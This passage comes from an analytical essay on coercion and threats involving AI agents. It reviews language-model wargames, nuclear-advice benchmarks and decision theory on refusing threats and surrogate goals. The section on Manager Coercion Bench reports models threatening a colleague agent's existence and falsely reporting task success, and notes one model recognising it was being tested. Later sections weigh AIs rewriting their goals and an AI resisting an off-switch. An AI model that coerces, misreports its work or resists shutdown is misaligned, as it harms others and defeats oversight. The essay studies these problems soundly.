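Payne counts an action as "nuclear-level" if it goes at least as far as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Opponents de-escalated on the turn after 25 per cent of the 268 such actions. The rate was lower after nuclear use, at 18 per cent in Payne's main text and 14 per cent, or four cases in 28, in an appendix. Conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") preceded de-escalation in 77 of 285 cases, or 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of those threats and often failed to act on them, so the figure mostly describes how opponents responded to one model.

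De-escalation also fell far short of compliance. Eight of the 30 options were concessions or withdrawals, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating option that models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their moves. By Sechser's standard for historical cases, few of these threats could have counted as successes.

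The effect of the threats is unclear because Payne does not report how often unthreatened opponents de-escalated. If they did so a quarter of the time, the threats had no effect. Players also lost territory if they de-escalated while their opponent escalated. Several briefings added to the pressure not to yield, including one in which players read that backing down would make their allies defect, so a model that refused to concede may simply have been following its instructions.

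### Deadlines and a reputation for restraint

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, when the side holding more territory would win. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

| | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
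| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In crises without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, or threatened more than it carried out. Its opponents detected this pattern, and Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had bluffed about nuclear weapons twice and kept doing less than it signaled. Claude escalated in response. GPT-5.2 often described the danger accurately but still held back.

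GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when there was a deadline. In one game it had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini expected an all-out conventional effort next. GPT-5.2 instead chose several battlefield nuclear strikes, which an accident escalated into an attack on the enemy's cities.

One explanation is that a reputation is worth protecting only while it can still be used, so GPT-5.2 had nothing left to gain from restraint on the last turns. But the deadline games also had different and often more alarming briefings, including one in which defeat meant the destruction of the regime. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

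### What the games say about Schelling's ideas

Payne finds support for Schelling's view that threats depend on what the other side expects as well as on weapons. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game despite having nuclear superiority. Its late attacks, like China's secret entry into the Korean War, surprised the other side but could not deter it.

Claude managed its reputation more successfully. At low levels of escalation its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases, and its opponents failed to adjust. The game gave players no way to bind themselves to their signals, so this is evidence about reputation, although Payne counts it as evidence for Schelling's ideas about commitment.

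The games give little support to the rationality of irrationality. Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns, and its actions matched its signals only half the time. It won four of its twelve games against other models, the worst record of the three. Other weaknesses may explain that record, but there is no sign that seeming erratic made opponents give way.

Payne also argues that credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it. When Claude played itself, the two sides crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. But the game between two GPT-5.2 players, whom Payne also classes as credible, lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The game between two Gemini players, both with low credibility, reached the nuclear level on turn 1. Three games are too few to support a general claim, and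 the results of these three conflict.

The finding that nuclear threats seldom made opponents yield in Payne's game is also a weak test of brinkmanship because the rules removed much of the fear that is supposed to make a target give way. A player that launched an all-out nuclear attack could gain territory and win, and mutual destruction followed only if both players launched on the same turn.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions how Payne designed and interpreted the accidents. The accidents could only make actions more escalatory, and they produced two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament. Gemini chose the third deliberately, in a scenario where it was told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

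### Nuclear advice without an opponent

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice instead of having them play a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation and the rest arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of five options to a real nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered 9,514 versions of the scenarios five times each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B.

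The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did.

GPT-5.2 looks cautious in one study and dangerous in the other, which gives a rough idea of how much the set-up matters. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2 per cent of its turns would do so in about a fifth of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of Payne's deadline games. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use or higher in all eight deadline games in the table. The comparison is inexact because Payne ranks threats against cities above battlefield use, so those threats also count as reaching that level.

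The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's results call for caution too, because any one of his games might have ended differently if replayed.

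The country a model was advising affected its choices more than the wording of the scenario did. On average, models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike changed a model's rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues point out that differences between countries may be sensible, because some states' doctrines rely on early nuclear threats. Their benchmark measures the advice a model gives before anyone responds, so it cannot show whether a model would yield to a threat.

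### The Greenland dispute

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) used eight language models to simulate the American attempt to acquire Greenland. Four were American (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three were Chinese (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1) and one was European (Mistral Large 3). The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada over five rounds. In each round they chose among eight actions, including making an offer, applying economic pressure, military posturing, appealing to an institution and conceding.

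In the English-language games, escalatory actions made up 10.7 per cent of choices at baseline. When the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, the share rose to 28.6 per cent, and all eight models escalated more. When the prompt instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the share was 10.9 per cent. Across all the English games, Claude Opus 4.7 escalated least, at 8.4 per cent, and Kimi K2.6 most, at 31.7 per cent.

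The data are seriously flawed: Adl and Williams classify only 2,185 of the archive's 3,615 games as containing real responses from models. Most of the others appear to come from a program that stood in for the models. Adl and Williams classify none of the Danish or Chinese games as real, and they label 317 of the English games as mock. They report that the United States won concessions without coercion in 1.9 per cent of usable games, but it did so in only nine of 2,037 English games.

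In English, the effect of the wording is large enough to take seriously. But the escalation rates combine all six roles, so they do not show whether Denmark or Greenland gave way when the United States applied pressure.

### A subordinate that refuses

A model can also make threats in an ordinary office. Compassion in Machine Learning, a research group, tested this in 2026 with an experiment called Manager Coercion Bench. A model needed another AI agent, a colleague named Atlas, to complete a small task such as tidying a data file, but Atlas always politely declined. The first model could keep pressing, report that the task was done or report that it had failed. Its instructions did not tell it to apply pressure. By default, the first model rated the pressure in each of its own messages on a nine-step scale, from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence.

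The experiment tested GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, each in 30 conversations per set-up. When the model was Atlas's peer, the four models from companies other than Anthropic threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, and the two Claude models did so in one of 60. Authority made the four more coercive. In a version that hid the scale from them, they made such threats in 109 of 240 conversations as Atlas's peer and in 166 of 240 as its manager.

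Grok and Gemini also falsely reported success in at least 20 of 30 conversations when they had no option to report failure. With that option, Grok never did so and Gemini did so once. The option did not reduce the threats.

Some of these threats may have been closer to warnings. In the scenario, Atlas faces decommissioning if it fails to deliver, so a model that mentions this may be describing something that would happen anyway. The experiment shows which models make such statements without being told to, but not whether the statements work, because Atlas never gives in. The group has since tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

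### Whether models yield to other agents

There is less evidence about how models respond to threats from other agents. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that threats changed other agents' decisions less than argument or deception did, and that in scheduling negotiations between equals, breakdowns in talks largely offset the gains from threats.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which a model acting for someone else must either give in to a threat or refuse. Their prompts instruct the model when to give in, because they wanted it to treat two kinds of threat alike. How often it gives in therefore depends on those instructions, and is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

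### What such games measure

In the crisis simulations, the models play or advise governments led by humans. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, so a model that wrote about using its unpredictable reputation may have been playing the role it was given. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. GPT-5.2, for example, never described unpredictability as a strategy. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another in this game, but much weaker evidence of how any of them would act when negotiating for a real client under its own name.

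Nothing real is at stake in the games. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may reason about nuclear war without it. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, as DeepSeek's written reasoning showed in 10 of 30 conversations in the manager experiment. DeepSeek tended to threaten Atlas's existence in those conversations, and the researchers could not rule out that recognising the test encouraged the threats.

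The models' training data include the literature of Cold War strategy. When a model explains its choice in terms of credibility or escalation, it may be repeating Schelling and Kahn, so its explanation is not independent support for their theories. Its choices are better evidence, but the same texts may have influenced them too.

Other games have produced calmer results. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. This surprised the researchers, who then raised the stakes. A War on the Rocks commentary on Payne's study praises its design but calls it too sweeping to conclude that AI in military decision-making will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation.

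A better test of whether models resist threats would give the same model the same demand many times, with and without a threat. The model would stand to lose something whether it conceded or refused, as in the threat game. Varying the probability of punishment would show when the model gives in and so provide an estimate of its critical risk, which none of these studies measures. Comparing the model with human players in the same game would show whether it is unusually stubborn. Adl and Williams recommend such a comparison for their own simulation, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included one.

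## Whether advanced AI agents should refuse threats

Experiments on today's language models show how they behave, not how a future AI agent ought to respond to a threat. Its designers may be able to choose. One option is a refusal policy, under which the agent never gives in to threats and makes sure that others know it. The argument for this policy has four premises:

1. Making a threat or carrying it out costs the coercer something.
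2. The coercer makes a threat only if it expects to gain from a concession.
3. The coercer can foresee how the target will respond.
4. The coercer has not already committed itself when it learns the target's policy.

If all four hold, an agent known for refusing will receive fewer threats. Like Schelling's commander, who burned a bridge to rule out retreat, the target has given up the option to concede, so the coercer has nothing to gain by making a threat.

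AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this reasoning in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under their theory, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that others may have predicted that output. In one example, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

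A victim who considers only what will happen after the letter arrives will pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer foresees this and sends the letter. An agent that follows functional decision theory compares policies instead. It refuses to pay, even after receiving the letter, because a policy of paying would lead to blackmail that a policy of refusing would almost certainly prevent.

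The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theory's recommendations in such cases "insane". His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares resembles Parfit's with Gauthier over whether an agent should act on a useful disposition after it has failed. But a designer does not have to settle that question, because the designer chooses before any threat arrives, when even a critic of the theory can see the advantage of a binding commitment. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, points out that someone building an agent that might face blackmail does better to build one that refuses.

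### How well refusal has to work

A policy of refusing threats can beat always conceding even if it doesn't stop every threat. It does so as long as the share of threats that coercers still make, multiplied by the share of those they carry out, is below the target's critical risk, which is 4/10 in the threat game.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions that make threats work, gives another example. Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to press a button that would destroy all of his $10,000 but cost her $500. The table compares her threat with the others.

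| Threat | Loss from conceding | Loss from punishment | Share made × share carried out must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The threat game** | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| **Alice's button** | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| **The threat game with nuclear war as the punishment** | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| **The automatic blackmail program** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this limit. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of refusers, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average, which is better than paying $1,000. If her error rate is 0.11 per cent, refusing loses $1,100 on average, and an agent following functional decision theory should pay. The common summary that such an agent should never give in is therefore wrong. In the threat game, a coercer that always punishes could misjudge almost 40 per cent of refusers before refusing became a mistake. But when a coercer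 asks for little and can do enormous harm, refusing is the better policy only if the coercer is an extremely good predictor, and few real coercers are.

A target can also make threats less attractive with a counterthreat. Suppose Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500, so the success rate she needs to break even rises from 33 to 71 per cent. Bob would lose $11,000 instead of $10,000, which lowers his critical risk only from 10 to 9 per cent. But Alice has to believe that Bob would press his button, so his counterthreat has the same credibility problem as any other threat.

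### Threats and hard bargains

An agent that refuses threats must be able to recognise them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an advanced AI that wants to become immune to blackmail. When two parties are dividing $100, refusing to settle for less than $80 seems close to blackmail, but insisting on $50 seems reasonable. So does a barista's refusal to hand over a coffee until the customer pays. The usual test compares the threatened act with what the party making the threat would otherwise have done, but that can be hard to establish.

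Mistaking warnings for threats can lead to large losses because a policy of refusing does not discourage warnings. Suppose an agent would face 100 demands like those in the threat game, of which 80 are threats and 20 are warnings, and it refuses them all. The policy prevents 72 of the threats, and coercers carry out half of the other eight. The agent loses 40 from those four punishments and 200 from the warnings, a total of 240. It would have lost 400 by conceding every time, so the policy is still worthwhile. But if 40 of the demands were warnings, the agent would lose 400 from the warnings alone.

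An AI coercer might exploit this difficulty by changing its own goals so that it wanted to punish a refusal, which would turn its threat into a warning. Some defenders of refusal answer that the agent should still treat the warning as a threat if the coercer adopted those goals to win concessions. This rule is sensible, but it requires the agent to know the coercer's history as well as its present payoffs.

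### What AI agents could commit to

In the Effective Altruism Foundation's 2020 research agenda, Jesse Clifton suggested that advanced AI systems might be able to read one another's source code, modify themselves and build sophisticated commitment devices. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz had studied how readable code affects the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Tennenholtz's version, the players submit programs that can read each other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

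An AI could prove its commitments by handing a task to a subagent bound to instructions that others can audit, an example from a successor agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2026. No president can offer an adversary that kind of proof. A coercer could use it to show that it will punish a refusal, and a target could use it to show that it will refuse.

Clifton also gave reasons why AI agents might find it harder to be credible. They lack the signals that evolution gave people, such as visible anger. Someone who reads a program's code can learn what it will output, but not whether the machine will act on that output. A company whose agent always refuses threats may still pay once the threat reaches its directors, so a coercer has to consider the company's policy as well as the agent's.

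Some promises require less trust because others can check afterwards, by watching what the agents do, whether they were kept. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study such commitments in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. One kind is "disarmament", a promise not to take certain actions. A promise never to concede would be a checkable promise of this kind if concessions were public, but not if the target could concede in secret.

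Better commitment does not by itself favour the target. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, summarise results showing that when players can commit themselves, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself. In the threat game, the coercer can guarantee 0 by making no threat, and the target can guarantee −4 by conceding. Commitment can therefore support an equilibrium with no threat, but also one in which the coercer makes a threat and the target concedes.

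*Factors of extortion scenarios* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can simulate each other perfectly, and adds that the worse predictor may have the advantage. If an AI can predict a human but the human cannot predict the AI, the human can commit himself, knowing that the AI will take this into account. The AI gains nothing by committing itself if the human cannot tell that it has.

### Coercers that commit first

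The fourth premise may be the easiest for a coercer to make false. The coercer can commit itself to the threat before it learns the target's policy, or send a subagent that has no power to withdraw the threat. In either case, the target's refusal will not stop the threat from being carried out.

Defenders of refusal distinguish threats from natural hazards. A target should get out of the way of a boulder that came loose by itself, but should not give in to a threat made because targets usually give in, since agents known to refuse will face fewer threats. But a coercer can reason the same way and ignore the target's commitment to refuse, so as to discourage refusals. When both reason this way, the target refuses, the coercer punishes, and both lose.

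Other considerations may favour the target, which only wants to be left alone, while a coercer has to use resources to get what it wants. Potential targets also have a common interest in resisting. But the coercer may benefit from choosing when to act and whom to threaten, since it can look for a target that has not yet committed to refusing.

A coercer that cannot read its target's policy must rely on how targets behave in general. A single target cannot deter the coercer by adopting a policy the coercer will never see, so each target would prefer that the others refuse and take the punishment. For this reason, *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good.

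If both sides can commit, each has a reason to do so first. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) warns that agents who commit too soon may bring about a disaster. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and the demands then add up to 120 per cent. Each could promise to relent if the other had made an incompatible commitment, but this would invite the other to demand more. Each may therefore prefer to commit unconditionally.

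Transparency can help because, as Clifton noted in the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, a country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday machine while the rival is still building it. It can also hurt, because an agent in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out its steering wheel if others can see it do so.

It is unclear whether highly capable agents would avoid commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent could resist the other side's influence by committing before simulating the other. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the method might stop a small overlap between two demands from ending in disaster. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most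 cases, but finds several common arguments for this view overconfident.

### Shared risk, madness and assurance

AI agents might find it easier than governments to threaten a limited risk of disaster. If they could run a lottery in code that both sides had inspected, they could easily build Schelling's roulette wheel in a box.

AI agents could also create a lot of unplanned risk. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that AI systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions and may make decisions in nanoseconds, which would leave people no time to correct a mistake. But brinkmanship works only if the target fears the disaster. An agent that has copies of itself elsewhere, or doesn't object to being shut down, might fear it much less than Khrushchev did.

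An agent whose code others can read should find it harder to pretend to be mad, but easier to actually acquire extreme preferences. Kavka thought a decent leader might need re-education before he could sincerely intend useless revenge, whereas a program might only have to rewrite its goals. In the negotiation over $100, an agent could make itself regard any share below $80 as a terrible loss, and the other party would probably give it the $80. A target of threats could protect itself the same way, by coming to hate giving in more than it fears the punishment.

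The same tools could make a coercer's promises more believable. Suppose a coercer has a 60 per cent chance of punishing a refusal and a 40 per cent chance of returning with a new demand after a concession. The prospect of further demands raises the target's critical risk from 40 to 67 per cent, so the target should refuse. If the coercer could prove that it would never return, the critical risk would fall to 40 per cent and the target should concede, even though punishment would be no more likely.

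Such a promise would also have to bind the coercer's successors. Goldstein argues that rapid growth in AI capabilities would make it hard for AI systems and people to trust each other's promises, because a system that accepts a bargain today may soon be strong enough to demand a better one. Some concessions would also directly change the balance of power. For example, an AI that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, so it would have to trust people not to exploit this.

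### What the record of states can teach

Threats between states fail for several reasons, and some of them would apply to AI agents more than others.

| Why the threat fails | Could the cause carry over to AI agents? |
|---|---|
| **The target doubts that the coercer will act** | Yes, if others cannot inspect the coercer. Verifiable commitments would reduce the doubt. |
| **The target expects harm or new demands even if it complies** | Yes. Fast growth in the coercer's power could make this worse, and verifiable promises could make it better. |
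| **Complying would be humiliating** | Only if the agent has picked up human reactions or acts for people who have them. |
| **Leaders fear the reaction at home** | Not for an agent acting alone, but its owners may answer to voters, shareholders or rivals. |

The last two causes may persist for some time. Clifton expected people to direct some advanced systems, and thought others might acquire humanlike habits in training, such as rejecting unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game. He proposed studying ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets, but acknowledged that it was unclear how much researchers could learn about AI systems from them. These cases seem most relevant to systems that humans direct.

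Uncertainty about strength could be worse between people and AI systems than it is among states. Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model, in which two sides either divide a prize or fight over it and destroy part of it. If a fight would destroy 20 per cent of the prize and each side thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each expects to get 40 per cent by fighting, so both do better with an even split. If each instead thinks its own chance is 70 per cent, each expects 56 per cent, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks people and AI systems could easily disagree in this way, because AI abilities are hard to measure and the two sides have never fought a war.

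One reading of the historical record is that coercion fails easily. Even states with armies won full compliance in only 41 per cent of the episodes in Sechser's data. The target has to hear the threat, believe it, trust that complying will prevent the punishment, and care less about what it would give up by complying than about what it would lose by refusing. An AI coercer would have to meet the same conditions.

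The opposite reading is that states' threats failed because they could not prove what they would do. If so, the historical record understates the danger from coercers that can bind themselves and prove it. This explanation is plausible where targets doubted that the coercer would carry out the punishment or keep its promise, but better proof would not have made Hanoi value the struggle in the South any less. The risk of having to carry out a threat has also discouraged states from binding themselves. That risk depends on payoffs, not human psychology, so it would apply to a machine too. Technology that lets a coercer prove its commitment could also let a target prove that it will refuse.

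The data do not separate failures that better commitment would have prevented from other failures, so they cannot show which reading is closer to the truth. The list of conditions for success is a safer guide to AI agents than the success rate.

### Conceding some of the time

A target can discourage threats without always refusing them, because it only has to refuse often enough that the coercer expects no gain. Yudkowsky has suggested using chance to decide when to refuse. Suppose a responder in the Ultimatum Game considers an even split of $10 fair, but the proposer offers only $4. If the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, it still gets $4 most of the time, but the proposer, who would keep $6, expects slightly less than the $5 that a fair offer would have brought.

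The same rule works in Chicken. Suppose that a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves gets −1, and a crash gives both −100. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gets 2 on average. Now one driver commits himself to going straight. If the other swerves with a probability of 97 per cent, the first driver's average payoff is

5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85.

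The second driver would have done better to accept the coin toss, which gives him an average payoff of about −4, compared with −100 if he never swerves.

In the threat game, a coercer that always punishes refusal breaks even if the target concedes a third of the time, so the target should concede slightly less often than that. It then loses about 8 per threat, only a little less than the 10 it would lose by always refusing. If the punishment is a war in which each side loses 100, the target can concede about 96 per cent of the time without giving the coercer a gain, and it loses about 7.7 per threat instead of 100. Conceding just below the break-even rate is therefore most valuable when carrying out the threat would badly hurt both sides, which is also when always refusing is most dangerous.

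To apply the rule, the target has to know the coercer's payoffs. If punishing lowers the coercer's payoff by only 1, the coercer gains about 0.67 on average from a target that concedes a third of the time. Against a coercer that can bluff for free, the target should always refuse. Coercers would therefore have reason to exaggerate how much punishing would hurt them.

The rule is also weak against repeated offers. A proposer could first demand $9 of the $10, which the responder accepts about five times in nine, and then offer an even split if the responder refuses. The proposer would get about $7.20 on average. To prevent this, the responder has to reject the later offer too or use the rule only for final offers, and either choice could spoil an honest attempt to find a better deal.

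### Surrogate goals

The other alternative is to accept that threats will sometimes succeed, and to make them harmless when they fail and are carried out. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate it with a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent negotiates for him. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Before any such threat, Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal by instructing it to care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

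Suppose the agent in the threat game concedes half the time and the coercer always punishes refusals. The table gives the average results.

| | Coercer | Person the agent represents |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary threat** | +1 | −7 |
| **Threat against the surrogate goal** | +1 | −2 |

The coercer is no worse off, so it has no reason to resist the change. The target can give it a reason to prefer the harmless threat by choosing a surrogate goal that makes carrying out the threat slightly less damaging to the coercer. If carrying out that threat lowered the coercer's payoff by 1.9 instead of 2, its average gain would rise from 1 to 1.05. A refusal policy would do better than this surrogate goal only if the share of threats still made, multiplied by the share carried out, was below 2/10 instead of 4/10. But refusal can discourage threats altogether, whereas a surrogate goal leaves them at least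 as profitable as before.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested several ways of giving language models a surrogate goal. A single prompt explaining the idea worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) made the models respond to threats against the surrogate goal in nearly the same way as to ordinary threats. So did a procedure in which the model detects a threat against the surrogate goal, translates it into the equivalent ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation in a fresh context that need not mention surrogate goals. This procedure also changed the models' behaviour in other situations the least.

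These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and from scenarios with only two possible responses. In preliminary trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. An agent that gives in to pointless threats is easy to exploit, whatever policy its designers intended, so a first step would be to teach agents which threats matter.

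Surrogate goals have problems too. The coercer must believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal. Clifton also saw a risk that the agent would adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third, and so on. Each new goal would have to be more attractive to threaten than the last, so the agent would give up more each time. People who expect failed threats to be harmless may also bargain more aggressively. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the other side will accept a surrogate goal only if it does not encourage higher demands. One solution may be for the agent to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that it really cares about the threats when it decides what to demand.

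Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every party at least as well off however they would have bargained without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) construct another for a version of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver −9. The players agree to play a symbolic game first and commit to real actions and payments that depend on its result. If both choose the symbolic equivalent of driving straight, they crash only five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve, so each gets −2 on average. Every other outcome is also at least as good for both players as in the original game. The incentives keep the same structure, so the players don't have to agree on who would have won the original game, but they do have to make a joint commitment that both can trust.

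Designers could rule out these options by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, in order to keep it under control. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center's agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human. But this exception would weaken a safety rule, and an AI could misuse it by misjudging whether a change counts as a surrogate goal or whether it can still reach a human.
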